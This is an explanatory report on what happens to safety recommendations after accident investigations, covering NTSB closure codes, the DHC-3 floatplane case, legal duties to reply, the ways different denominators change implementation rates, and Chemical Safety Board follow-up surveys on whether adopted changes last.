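# Why accident investigation recommendations go unimplemented, and what that predicts for learning from AI incidents

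## What happens to a safety recommendation after an investigation?

A safety recommendation is a proposal for action that investigators address to a named body after an accident, to prevent a recurrence. The recipient may be a regulator, a manufacturer, a hospital, a trade union or a government department. Investigators usually cannot force the recipient to act. They send the recommendation and assess any reply, and the correspondence can continue for years before they decide to stop tracking the recommendation. This decision is called closure, and investigators sometimes close a recommendation that nobody has acted on.

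### Who makes recommendations

The best-documented recommendations come from investigation boards, which are permanent bodies that investigate accidents to prevent recurrence and have no power to punish or regulate. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) covers aviation, roads, railways, shipping and pipelines. It has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, including 131 in 2025, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) covers only aviation, and the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) covers chemical accidents.

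A government sets up a public inquiry after a single event, usually a disaster or a scandal. Many British inquiries run under the Inquiries Act 2005, which lets the chair compel witnesses and documents but bars the panel from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability. An inquiry dissolves once it reports, so it has no staff left to check what became of its recommendations.

Coroners in England and Wales also issue something like recommendations. A coroner is a judicial officer who investigates violent, unnatural or unexplained deaths. A coroner who finds a risk of further deaths must send a prevention of future deaths report to whoever could act. Reporting was discretionary until the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, according to the Chief Coroner's *Reports to prevent future deaths (PFDs)*, a chapter of the coroners' bench book. The coroner names the danger and leaves the remedy to the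 recipient, so these reports are less specific than a board's recommendations.

A post-mortem is an organisation's own written review of an incident, usually with a list of fixes. Each fix is called an action item and ideally has an owner and a deadline. The organisation both writes and receives the list, and outsiders may never see it. AI developers' reviews of their own incidents are post-mortems.

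### Why boards have no power to enforce

Lawmakers left that power out on purpose. *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which governs air accident investigation in the European Union, makes prevention the sole objective, "without apportioning blame or liability". According to its preamble, air safety depends on people reporting what went wrong, so investigators need a non-punitive setting, and what witnesses tell them should not be used against those witnesses. A mechanic who may have left out a part is well placed to explain how such mistakes happen, but has good reason to keep quiet in front of a prosecutor.

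According to the same preamble, separating the board from the regulator is also meant to avoid conflicts of interest and outside interference. The regulator's rules may be among the causes of an accident, so a board that also wrote the rules would sooner or later have to investigate itself.

The NTSB depends on other people's goodwill to get its recommendations implemented. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, it tells recipients, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment."

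### From wreckage to closure: the DHC-3 recommendations

On September 4, 2022, a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter floatplane pitched nose-down out of level flight and crashed into Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing the pilot and all nine passengers. Within days of starting to examine the recovered wreckage, investigators found that the horizontal stabilizer trim actuator had come apart, according to the NTSB's *Flight Control System Failure Leads to Fatal Floatplane Crash* (2023). The actuator tilts the tailplane to help the pilot raise or lower the nose. A clamp nut holds it together, but the lock ring, a small ring of wire that stops the nut from unscrewing, was missing.

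Besides that probable cause, the NTSB's *Abrupt Loss of Pitch Control and Water Impact* describes two lesser problems. Maintenance staff had fitted a moisture seal that the manufacturer had never approved, and its friction could make the nut unscrew faster once the ring was gone. The maintenance documents also had gaps, such as not stating how many holes a clamp nut may have or how tightly to fasten it. The NTSB did not count those gaps among the causes of the crash, but it still made recommendations about them because a board whose purpose is prevention can act on any hazard it finds.

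A board can also issue recommendations before its final report. On October 26, 2022, seven weeks after the crash, the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its Canadian counterpart, Transport Canada. It asked them to require every DHC-3 operator to carry out a one-time inspection of the lock ring (NTSB, 2022). The FAA published an order requiring the inspection on November 2.

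Recommendations that can wait are drafted more slowly. AAIB's *What is a Safety Recommendation?* (2018) describes the agency's procedure. Investigators first raise the problem with those able to fix it, and if it is fixed at once, no recommendation follows. Otherwise a committee checks whether the evidence supports the proposal and whether the intended recipient is the right one, and then the recipient sees a draft. In the EU, investigators must invite comments from the authorities concerned and, through them, from the manufacturer and the operator before publishing a final report. The recipient has often had months to think about a recommendation before it formally arrives.

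The final DHC-3 report came out in autumn 2023. The NTSB asked the FAA and Transport Canada to require a second locking device, so that one missing ring could no longer bring down an aircraft. Three more recommendations went to the company that held the design approval, Viking Air, now De Havilland Aircraft of Canada. The board numbered them A-23-6, A-23-7 and A-23-8, where A stands for aviation, 23 for the year, and the last number for the order in which the board adopted them.

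From that point a recommendation has a status, which is automatically set to "Open, await response" at the start. The NTSB asks the recipient to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, with a timetable for the work. It also asks for an update at least once a year. Staff evaluate the reply, and the board's members approve or change the evaluation. If the recipient has only promised to act, the recommendation stays open.

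De Havilland Canada's answers to the three were as follows, by the NTSB's account:

- **A-23-6:** the company rewrote the maintenance manual to make the lock ring a single-use part. Mechanics now replace it whenever they repair or dismantle the actuator, instead of judging whether the old one will do.
- **A-23-7:** it sent all DHC-3 operators a message that the moisture seals were not approved, and told them to get in touch if they found any.
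- **A-23-8:** it added clearer assembly and inspection steps to the manual, among them a check that the clamp nut has only one drilled hole.

The NTSB closed all three recommendations on April 15, 2026, after judging that these actions adequately addressed the problems. That was about two and a half years after the report and more than three and a half years after the crash. The board expects closure to take several years, so this timing was ordinary.

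All three answers are documents. Safety specialists call such measures weak actions because they use training, reminders or new policies and so rely on people's memory. Strong actions change equipment or system design. The strong action in this case was the second lock, which had to come from the regulators. Transport Canada ordered repeated inspections in December 2024 but left the second lock optional. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Viking Air Limited* (2025) proposed making it compulsory within 330 flight hours, at an estimated cost of $2,240 for each of 64 US-registered aircraft. The FAA kept the requirement in its final rule, effective September 29, 2025.

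By the time the final report appeared, the seaplane operator Kenmore Air had designed a wire to secure the actuator and sent more than 30 kits to other DHC-3 operators, according to AVweb's *NTSB Confirms Otter Crash Cause, Fix Already Certified*. So neither the need to invent a fix nor its expense explains the two years between the report and the rule.

### What "closed" can mean

The board judged the outcome of the three DHC-3 recommendations satisfactory. Many other recommendations are closed without a satisfactory outcome, and the NTSB uses codes to distinguish the types of closure. The definitions below come from the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions*.

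| Closed status | When the board uses it | Did the recipient act? |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds recommended action | The recipient did more than the board had in mind | Yes |
| Acceptable action | The recipient did what the board asked | Yes |
| Acceptable alternate action | The recipient met the objective in another way | Yes |
| Unacceptable action | The recipient disagrees and more letters would not change its position, or it missed the time goals | No, or not in time |
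| Unacceptable action, no response received | The recipient never replied | Not as far as the board knows |
| Reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the board that the idea was ineffective or harmful, that it already complied, or that the board had picked the wrong body | Only if it already complied |
| No longer applicable | Events overtook the proposal: the company went out of business, say | Not necessarily |
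| Superseded | A newer recommendation covers the same problem better | Not necessarily |

Two further codes record whether the recipient's response was acceptable or unacceptable at the moment a newer recommendation took over.

Among the open codes, "Open, unacceptable response" deserves the most attention. The board uses it when a recipient disagrees or moves too slowly, but the board still thinks it has enough evidence to ask again. It uses "Closed, unacceptable action" when it is no longer willing to keep asking, though the recipient may be behaving in exactly the same way.

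After a 2008 helicopter crash killed nine people, seven of them firefighters, the NTSB asked the US Forest Service to make sure that firefighters could undo their seat belts and open the exits while wearing their gloves. The Forest Service changed its glove rules and pre-flight checks, and also required quick-release buckles in every helicopter it hires. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* records that the board closed the recommendation, A-10-164, in February 2024 as exceeding what it had asked.

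In recommendation A-18-031, from the same archive, the NTSB urged the FAA in 2018 to have existing airliners fitted with cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound instead of two. The FAA did not require it. In 2024 the board replaced A-18-031 with a new recommendation, A-24-009, which had the same aim. A-18-031 counts as closed, although the FAA's 2026 requirement for 25-hour recorders covers only newly built aircraft and most of the existing fleet still keeps only two hours of sound.

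When a recommendation has several recipients, the NTSB gives each recipient a status and the recommendation an overall status, which is the most common one among the recipients still open. In the board's example, two of the five open recipients have given acceptable responses, one has given an unacceptable response, one has not answered and one is awaiting evaluation. The overall status is therefore "Open, acceptable response".

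Other boards use "closed" differently again. For AAIB recommendations from before 2019, it meant little more than that the AAIB expected no further reply. For later ones, it means that the planned actions are complete, or that the recipient planned none and the AAIB marked the response "not adequate". The AAIB bases its top mark, "adequate", on the reply rather than on the work done. The CSB tells the public that it closes recommendations when it has evidence of appropriate action, but its codes include a closed status for recipients who refuse or have sent nothing after 270 days. Comparing closure figures across boards therefore requires first checking what each board's codes mean.

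### Who must reply, and by when

Some recipients have a legal duty to respond to a recommendation by a deadline. They must say what they will do about it, or explain why they will do nothing. The main texts that set out this duty are section 1135 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, Article 18 of the consolidated version of the European Union's air accident regulation, and regulation 29 of *The Coroners (Investigations) Regulations 2013* (2013). Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, covers aviation worldwide.

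| Law | Who must reply | Deadline | What the reply must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 U.S.C. 1135 | The US Secretary of Transportation | 90 days from receipt | Full adoption, part adoption or refusal; a timetable for whatever the Secretary adopts; reasons for whatever the Secretary refuses |
| ICAO Annex 13 | States | 90 days from the date of the covering letter | Action taken or under consideration, or reasons for none |
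| EU Regulation 996/2010 | Every recipient | 90 days from receipt | Action taken or under consideration, with the time needed where appropriate, or reasons for none |
| Coroners' regulations | Every recipient under a duty to respond | 56 days from sending, unless the coroner extends it | Action taken or proposed, with a timetable, or an explanation for none |
| Inquiries Act 2005 | Nobody | None | Nothing |

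In the United States, section 1135 requires only the Secretary of Transportation to respond formally to NTSB recommendations. This duty covers the FAA, which is part of the Secretary's department, but the FAA describes it as applying to any recipient. The NTSB can only ask manufacturers, airlines, unions and state governments to respond. "We would appreciate a response within 90 days," it wrote in a letter after an engine failure on a Southwest Airlines flight in 2018. De Havilland Canada, a private company in another country, also had no duty under section 1135 to respond to the three recommendations it received.

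Besides a reply to each recommendation, the statute requires the Secretary of Transportation to report to Congress each year on the NTSB's recommendations about airlines, explaining any refusals or missed deadlines. The NTSB must publish every recommendation and response, and a 2024 amendment requires it to do so online for free. The same 2024 act repealed the requirement for a separate yearly report to Congress on regulatory status.

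Under the EU regulation, recipients have 90 days to reply to a recommendation, and investigators then have 60 days to tell them whether the reply is adequate. Investigators must give reasons if they disagree with a decision to take no action. Recipients must have a procedure for monitoring their own progress. Member states must set penalties for breaches of the regulation, but the examples in its preamble are leaks, obstruction and failure to report an accident, and don't include late or missing replies. Britain has kept both time limits since leaving the EU.

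Annex 13 binds states and reaches companies only through national law. South Africa's version, the *Civil Aviation Regulations, 2011* (acts.co.za, 2011), requires the official in charge of accident investigation to reply to the state or organisation that made the proposal within 90 days of the date of transmittal.

Coroners' reports have the shortest deadline and the widest range of recipients. In April 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued an optional form for replies, the *Regulation 29 Response Template* (2026), to get recipients to address the coroner's concerns directly. The visible consequence of not replying is publicity. In early 2025 the Chief Coroner published a first list of organisations that had not replied. The law firm Mills & Reeve counted 36 names on it, 16 of them from health and care.

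Public inquiries often deal with the gravest events, but they have the weakest legal follow-up. The Inquiries Act 2005, as passed, provides for publication of the report but does not require anyone to respond to its recommendations. Whether and how soon a government responds depends on convention, political pressure, and whether the bereaved and the press keep asking.

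## How often are recommendations carried out?

For US transport, the usual answer is about four in five. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the board has closed since 1967. This acceptance rate is the share of closed recommendations whose outcome the board judged acceptable, so it leaves out those still open, including some that recipients have resisted for years.

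The NTSB's overall rate has hardly changed in decades. The yearly figures in its *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* (2009) start at 80.5 percent in 1988, end at 82.2 percent in 2008, and never change by more than 0.4 points from one year to the next. The board does not define the figures there, but their steadiness is what one would expect of a cumulative rate going back to 1967. Even if recipients had refused all 125 recommendations that the NTSB closed as acceptable or unacceptable in 2025, the overall rate would have fallen only from 82 percent to about 81. Because the rate covers half a century of recommendations, it is a poor guide to what will happen to one issued today.

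### What became of 187 aviation recommendations

A better method is to take everything a board issued in a few years and see where it ended up. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations Through Content and Sentiment*, did this for the 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019. The FAA received 131 of them. By January 31, 2025, when even the newest was five years old, they stood as follows:

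- **80 closed acceptably.** In 68 cases the recipient did what the board asked, in 11 it met the aim in another way, and in one it did more.
- **29 closed unacceptably.** Three of these gave way to newer recommendations about the same unsolved problem.
- **9 closed for other reasons.** Five recipients no longer existed. The board reconsidered the other four, typically because the recipient had fixed the problem in the weeks before the recommendation formally arrived.
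- **69 still open.** The board was content with the response to 55 and dissatisfied with the response to 14.

The success rate depends on which of these groups go into the denominator.

| Denominator | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything issued | 80 of 187 | 43% |
| Everything closed | 80 of 118 | 68% |
| Everything closed with a verdict, acceptable or unacceptable | 80 of 109 | 73% |

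All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is harsh on recipients because it counts a half-finished regulation the same as a refusal. The third is generous because it leaves out the 14 open recommendations whose recipients were already resisting. Counting those 14 as failures lowers the success rate to 80 of 123, or 65 percent.

The middle row is the NTSB's own measure, and it is 14 points below the long-run rate of 82 percent. Even if recipients eventually carried out all 69 open recommendations, the batch would reach 149 of 187, or just under 80 percent, which is still below the long-run rate. If they carried out only the 55 that seemed to be on course, it would reach 72 percent.

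*Up in the Air*, by the journalists Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, found a similar pattern over a longer period. It covers the NTSB's aviation recommendations since 2000, of which 1,396 went to the FAA. The board had closed nearly a quarter of those as unacceptable or replaced them with newer ones, and another 187 were still open (coincidentally the same number as in Roggow). The FAA can therefore have carried out at most a little over 60 percent. This figure is rough, because the FAA had not necessarily refused the recommendations that were replaced. Still, both studies suggest that a recent aviation recommendation is less likely to be carried out than the 82 percent figure implies.

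### How long closure takes

The 118 closed recommendations in Roggow's batch took an average of 1,381 days (nearly four years) to close, ranging from 84 days to 2,836 (almost eight years). This average underestimates the time for the whole batch because it excludes the 69 recommendations that were still open, all of them already older than 1,381 days.

Roggow also sorted the closed recommendations by how long they took to close, which gives a figure that the open ones cannot distort. The board had closed 79 of the 187 within 1,766 days, so more than half were still open after almost five years.

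Time to closure can be longer than time to action, because some of the delay in these statistics is correspondence about work the recipient had already done. In 2018 the NTSB urged the FAA to ban commercial passenger flights with open doors if the passengers' harnesses were hard to release quickly. The FAA imposed the ban three days later, but the board took 129 days to close the recommendation. After an urgent recommendation about unsafe wiring in Piper PA-31T aeroplanes, the FAA issued its order more than two months before the board closed the recommendation.

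In other cases nothing had happened. Recommendation A-16-34 asked the FAA to require flight data recorders on the aircraft of charter and commuter operators. The NTSB has repeated it five times, and in early 2025 still classified it as open with an unacceptable response. Featherston and colleagues counted at least 19 deaths in the later accidents that led the board to repeat it, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant and the eight others killed in a 2020 helicopter crash. A companion recommendation, A-16-36, asked for formal safety management systems at the same operators. The FAA made them compulsory in 2024, after the board had repeated the request seven times.

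### Which kinds did worse

Roggow also sorted the recommendations by subject. Most had more than one subject, so the rows below overlap. The success rates are calculated from the study's counts and cover only recommendations closed with a verdict.

| Subject | Closed acceptably | Closed unacceptably | Success rate | Open, unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people interact with equipment | 21 | 4 | 84% | 3 |
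| Procedures | 25 | 8 | 76% | 2 |
| *All recommendations* | *80* | *29* | *73%* | *14* |
| Company, management, staffing or regulatory issues | 37 | 18 | 67% | 11 |
| Training | 16 | 10 | 62% | 3 |
| Experience and knowledge | 16 | 10 | 62% | 6 |
| Missing or inaccurate information | 7 | 6 | 54% | 5 |

Training ranks surprisingly low. It is a weak action and usually cheaper than new equipment, so one might expect recipients to agree to it readily. But only 26 closed recommendations were about training, and a gap of this size could easily be chance.

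The pattern for management and regulatory issues is firmer. They came up in 29 of the 43 recommendations that the board had marked unacceptable, whether open or closed, and in 37 of the 80 successes. But Roggow compared 23 subjects, so one gap of this size could arise by chance. Roggow also did all the coding alone and ran no statistical tests, so the table is more useful for deciding what to investigate further than for predicting what will happen to a given recommendation.

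### Refusals that stay open

A refusal lowers the acceptance rate only once the board closes the recommendation. The NTSB's figures for federal agencies show how much this matters. The first two columns of numbers count recommendations closed during 2025, and the last counts all those still open at the end of that year.

| Agency | Closed acceptably in 2025 | Closed unacceptably in 2025 | Open, unacceptable response |
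|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Federal Transit Administration | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Office of the Secretary of Transportation | 0 | 0 | 4 |
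| **Total** | **36** | **7** | **197** |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for road vehicles, had a 100 percent acceptance rate for the year but also had more outstanding unacceptable responses than any other agency. The FAA's rate was 60 percent, because the board had given up on six recommendations to it. Ranking agencies by acceptance rate would put NHTSA first and the FAA last, although the two had almost the same number of outstanding unacceptable responses.

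Adding up NHTSA's row to conclude that the agency carries out five recommendations in 67 would be just as unsound, because the five closures come from a single year, while the 62 refusals built up over many. A fair rate for NHTSA would require Roggow's method of choosing a set of years and following every recommendation issued in them.

The same problem affects comparisons between modes of transport. In 2025 the NTSB closed 17 aviation recommendations as acceptable and eight as unacceptable, so 68 percent were acceptable, the same as in Roggow's batch. For all other modes together, it closed 96 as acceptable and four as unacceptable. Recipients outside aviation may well be more cooperative, but the board also closed none of its recommendations to the railway regulator as unacceptable that year, while 38 remained open with unacceptable responses. Aviation's rate is lower partly because the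 board closed some of the recommendations that aviation recipients had refused, instead of leaving them open.

### One recommendation, many recipients

The NTSB's annual report gives two totals for the recommendations the board issued in 2025. The first, 131, counts each recommendation once, and the second, 302, counts it once for every recipient. After a gas explosion at a Pennsylvania candy factory killed seven people, the board addressed recommendations to all 50 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia, along with federal agencies, trade bodies and the companies involved. A single recommendation to the states and the two other jurisdictions adds one to the first total and 52 to the second.

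Counting by recipient can also give one recommendation several results. Two of the recommendations in Roggow's batch asked the FAA and three companies that run contract control towers to teach controllers about recent midair collisions. The three companies did so to the board's satisfaction, but the FAA did not. Each recommendation therefore counts as three successes and one failure, instead of the single result it would have if counted by recommendation.

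The annual report counts closures by recipient, not by recommendation, and most of the year's 113 acceptable closures were for recommendations issued in earlier years. Dividing those closures by the 131 recommendations issued that year therefore doesn't give a valid success rate, though the result would be 86 percent.

The NTSB's website, as updated in August 2026, gives different closure figures for the same year, with 67 acceptable and nine unacceptable, compared with 113 and 12 in the annual report. Notes in both sources give the same counting rule, under which issued recommendations count once and closures count by recipient, so the rule cannot explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that the website actually counts each closed recommendation once. The website lists three urgent closures and the annual report lists 16 acceptable ones, which is consistent with a few urgent recommendations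 having many recipients. The acceptance rate is nearly the same in both sources, at 88 and 90 percent, but comparisons of the number of closures from year to year need to use a single source.

### Closure rates at the Chemical Safety Board

The CSB publishes a figure that resembles the NTSB's but measures something different. By September 30, 2025, the board had closed 902 of the 1,025 recommendations it had ever issued, which its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) presents as a "closure rate" of 88 percent. The report describes all 902 as "successfully closed" but does not give the number of recipients who had done what the board asked.

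A board's closure rate rises whenever it closes recommendations faster than it issues them, even if every recipient refused to act. The CSB closed 51 and issued 25 in that fiscal year, which raised its rate from about 85 percent to 88 percent. Chuck Barbee, the board's director of recommendations, said staff are happy to close more than they issue "because our numbers get better", according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*. He added that the closures also represent safety gaps that organisations have had a chance to fix.

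An older page does separate the outcomes. The CSB's *Recommendations Statistics*, as it stood in January 2017, listed 788 recommendations, of which the board had closed 599:

- 523 closed acceptably, including eight by alternative means and 14 that went beyond the request
- 23 closed after an unacceptable action or no response
- 44 closed as no longer applicable
- 9 closed as reconsidered or superseded

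Recipients had therefore carried out 66 percent of all recommendations issued, 87 percent of those closed and 96 percent of those closed with a verdict. The closure rate was then 76 percent. It had reached 84 percent by December 2020, according to a counter on the CSB's *RSS Feeds* page, and 88 percent by October 2026, when the CSB's *Board Votes* page listed 932 of 1,061 recommendations as closed. The later totals don't include how many recommendations were carried out, so they can't show whether recipients became more or less willing to act after 2017.

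On the measure the two boards share, successes as a percentage of closed recommendations, the CSB's 87 percent in 2017 is higher than the NTSB's 82 percent. This doesn't establish that the CSB is more persuasive, because the boards address different kinds of recipient. A company that has just had an explosion may find it easier to change one plant than a regulator does to change the rules for an industry. The CSB also had 120 recommendations, 15 percent of its total, waiting for a reply or for its own evaluation, with outcomes still unknown. Comparing the CSB's 66 percent with Roggow's 43 percent would be even less sound, because the recommendations had different amounts of time to succeed. The CSB figure covers everything since 1998, including many recommendations that were well over a decade old, while Roggow's were between five and ten years old.

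Britain's AAIB can't be included in this comparison because its top mark, "adequate", rates the recipient's reply, so a percentage based on it would measure what recipients promised to do. Even the American figures record only what the board believed when it closed the file, which is why the CSB later goes back to some recipients to check that the change has lasted.

### Coroners' reports: counting the replies

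The available statistics on the reports that coroners in England and Wales send to prevent future deaths mostly show who replied. Recipients have a legal duty to respond. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, the Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project at King's College London, found that 1,495 reports (28 percent) had received no response and another 741 (14 percent) only some of the responses due, leaving 58 percent with a full set. The law firm TLT, citing the same tracker, says 25.2 percent of responses were overdue on July 1, 2025.

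Response rates differ widely between organisations of the same type. *Deaths in the NHS* (Richards, 2024) compared England's ambulance services, which all had the same legal duty and deadline for responding. The South East Coast and Yorkshire services had published responses to two-thirds of the reports they received, compared with 35 percent for the London service.

These figures probably overstate non-response somewhat, because the tracker relies on what the judiciary publishes. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* promises publication only "in most cases", so a recipient may have replied to the coroner without the reply appearing online. The Chief Coroner's official list avoids this problem, because staff add a name only after the coroner's office has confirmed that it received nothing. But each edition covers a short period. The Courts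 and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026), published on June 30, 2026, covers replies due between December 13, 2025 and June 14, 2026. The length of that list is little guide to older reports, and it can't be used to check the tracker's running total.

A reply also doesn't show that the recipient fixed the problem. Community Living's *Reducing risks of further deaths* points out that nobody is responsible for checking the replies. When a hospital writes that it has already changed its procedures, the coroner has no power to test the claim and no role in following it up after the inquest. The 58 percent therefore cannot be compared with the NTSB's 82 percent. The NTSB's figure counts recommendations that the board judged complete, while the coroners' figure counts replies, including those that explain why the recipient will do nothing. The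 share of coroners' reports that led to a change must be lower than the share that drew a full reply, unless many recipients act without writing back, and no one collects the data needed to check this.

### Public inquiries: 2,625 recommendations and little tracking

British public inquiries made 2,625 recommendations between 1990 and 2017, according to a count by the Institute for Government, a think tank, cited in *The future for Public Inquiries* (Warwick, 2024). There were 68 inquiries in that period, so each made nearly 39 recommendations on average. Nobody knows how many of these the government and other recipients carried out. Parliament's select committees gave a dedicated follow-up to only six of the inquiries. For most of the recommendations, there is "no good account of their implementation, or the lack thereof", Shepheard writes in *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver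 change*, an article for the Institute.

The evidence is instead a collection of cases. After the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, an explosion on a North Sea oil platform, government and industry changed how they ran offshore operations, and there has been no repeat. The Dunblane inquiry, which followed a school shooting, led to strict gun laws. But the inquest into the London bombings of July 7, 2005 found that nobody had acted on a 1988 recommendation from the inquiry into the King's Cross Underground station fire, which called for better radio communication between transport and emergency workers. The inquiry into the murders by the doctor Harold Shipman recommended changes to how doctors certify deaths, and a later inquiry into poor care at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire had to recommend them again.

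Such a list can't show how often recommendations are carried out. Its failures surfaced because a second disaster led to an investigation that looked back at the first. Ignored recommendations that have not yet led to another disaster leave no comparable record, and neither do modest ones that a department carried out without telling anybody. Emma Norris of the Institute for Government told a House of Lords committee that departments do implement recommendations and somebody does monitor them "sometimes", but that the process is "ad hoc" (UK Parliament transcript). In December 2025, the Institute still wrote in *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025) that inquiries too often fail to deliver meaningful change. This is an informed judgement, but it isn't based on a measured percentage.

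The word "accepted" also means different things for inquiries and boards. The NTSB's acceptance rate counts a recommendation once the recipient has finished the work, whereas a British government that accepts a recommendation has only agreed with it. In 2014 a Lords committee made 33 recommendations on how to improve the inquiry system itself, and the government accepted 19 of them, or 58 percent. Warwick reports that when another Lords committee checked ten years later, the government had implemented none of the 19.

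## Does closing a recommendation remove the hazard?

A recommendation makes people safer only if the recipient accepts it, acts on it and keeps the change in place, and the change prevents harm. After a dust explosion and fire at an ink factory in New Jersey, for example, the CSB asked US Ink to install automatic fire alarms. The company did so, and the board closed the recommendation. At that point the board could not know whether the alarms would still be working five years later, or whether they would ever save anyone.

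### Accepted but not carried out

British ministers sometimes accept a recommendation many years before they finish acting on it. In the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee's *2nd Special Report* (2024), an expert panel rated the government's progress on five patient safety recommendations. ITV News' *Government 'failed' to act on patient safety recommendations, post-Lucy Letby report finds* (2024) reports that the committee commissioned the work after the case of Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted of murdering babies in her care. The panel picked the five recommendations, which covered maternity safety and leadership, staff training, and whether staff can safely raise concerns, from inquiries and reviews whose recommendations the government had accepted since 2010.

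The panel rated overall progress as "requires improvement", the second-lowest of the four grades that England's care regulator uses. It rated one recommendation "good" and recognised that the Covid-19 pandemic may have slowed the work, The Sunday Post reported. But the government had accepted four of the five recommendations at least nine years earlier, and in two cases the guidance or legislation it had promised was late, according to a passage quoted by Patient Safety Learning (2024). The committee published the government's reply almost ten months later, in its *2nd Special Report* (2025).

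The panel chose the five by hand, so its ratings can't show what share of accepted recommendations the government carries out. But they do show that an "accepted" recommendation can be a promise the government made nearly a decade ago.

It is hard to say what would count as implementing some recommendations, so a department could truthfully report that it had acted even if staff noticed no difference. In 2015, a review by the barrister Robert Francis recommended that every organisation providing NHS care foster a culture in which all staff feel safe to speak up. NHS England later issued several guides on how to do this. Patient Safety Learning told the panel that it could find no public plan for checking who used the guides, and that staff surveys and whistleblowers' accounts still pointed to blame and fear in much of the service.

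The same gap exists for the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in a London tower block in 2017. The government accepted all 58 recommendations in the inquiry's final report, nine of them only in principle. By February 2026, 17 months after that report, it had formally discharged ten of the 58 and two from the inquiry's first report, according to the law firm Edwin Coe's *The Government's Annual Report 2026 on its response to the Grenfell Tower* (2026). It is too early to say that the other 48 have failed, but counting acceptances would already show complete success.

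### Do the changes last?

The CSB follows up with some recipients after closing their recommendations because an auditor told it to. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Track Adherence to Closed Recommendations* (2007) warned that the board did not follow up on closed recommendations, so it might not know if recipients had returned to their old practices. The auditors checked 35 recommendations themselves by interviewing the 13 recipients, by phone or on site, and collecting records. They found that all 35 changes were still in place.

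The board has since published three surveys of its own: the *Fiscal Year 2010 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (CSB, 2010), the *Fiscal Year 2015 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (Tinney, 2015), and the *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (CSB, 2022). They relied mainly on postal questionnaires.

| Check | Closed recommendations in the period | Selected | Outcome known | Still in effect |
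|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general, 2007 | 176 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| CSB, 2010 | 78 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Tinney, 2015 | 201 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| CSB, 2022 | 156 | 22 | 18 | 15 |

For the latest survey, staff began with all 156 recommendations that the board closed in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. They removed 45 that nobody had implemented. In some of these cases the recipient had refused or never replied, and in others the board had changed its mind or events had made the proposal irrelevant. Staff then set aside 18 regulations and 28 industry guides and standards, after confirming separately that all were still in force. They also removed four one-off announcements, which left 61 recommendations.

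A federal agency needs special approval to survey ten or more members of the public within a year, so the CSB wrote to only nine organisations, covering 22 recommendations. Staff favoured recommendations that mattered nationally, involved continuing work and had a status they could not check from public sources.

Eight organisations answered for 18 recommendations and reported that 15 (83 percent) were still in effect. The oil company Chevron declined to take part, so four more went unanswered. Counting those four, the share still in effect would be between 68 percent (15 of 22), if Chevron had dropped them all, and 86 percent (19 of 22), if it had kept them all. One of the four required a technical review before anyone lowered the pipe thickness that triggers an alert in the inspection database. An outsider could not easily see whether a refinery had stopped doing these reviews.

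One of the three lapses was US Ink's fire alarm system. The factory had shut and no longer needed the alarms, so counting this lapse as a failure makes the result look slightly worse than it was. The CSB gives no reason for the other two.

Going back to the full 156 shows how much the board still did not know:

| What had become of the 156 closed recommendations | Number |
|---|---|
| Never implemented | 45 |
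| One-off announcements, completed | 4 |
| Regulations, guides and standards that staff found still in force | 46 |
| Other changes still in effect, according to the recipient | 15 |
| Other changes no longer in effect | 3 |
| Other changes the board did not ask about, or got no answer on | 43 |

Even the favourable rows need some caution. A regulation can stay in force while companies ignore it. The 15 are based only on what recipients reported, because the questionnaire mostly asked them to tick "yes" or "no" and nobody visited the sites. A company has reason not to tell a federal agency that it has abandoned a safety measure, although the admitted lapses suggest that some answered honestly.

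Nine organisations hand-picked by staff are a thin basis for generalising, although the CSB concluded that the sample was good enough. The survey also reached recipients only a few years after closure, so it would miss the slower forgetting that happens as managers retire and companies change hands. Programmes can lapse even in a short period. One company told the CSB in 2010 that its programme had struggled until senior managers reviewed it the year before, so its answer might have been different if the questionnaire had arrived earlier.

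The surveys also give a figure missing from the CSB's published totals, the share of closed recommendations that nobody had implemented. It was 13 percent in the first survey, 12 percent in the second and 29 percent in the third. The figure includes recommendations that the board had withdrawn or that no longer applied, and the second survey may have counted replaced recommendations differently, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean more refusals. Still, a larger share of closures in the third survey involved no change. Under the board's rules, a fourth survey was due in 2025, but the CSB listed only three in January 2026.

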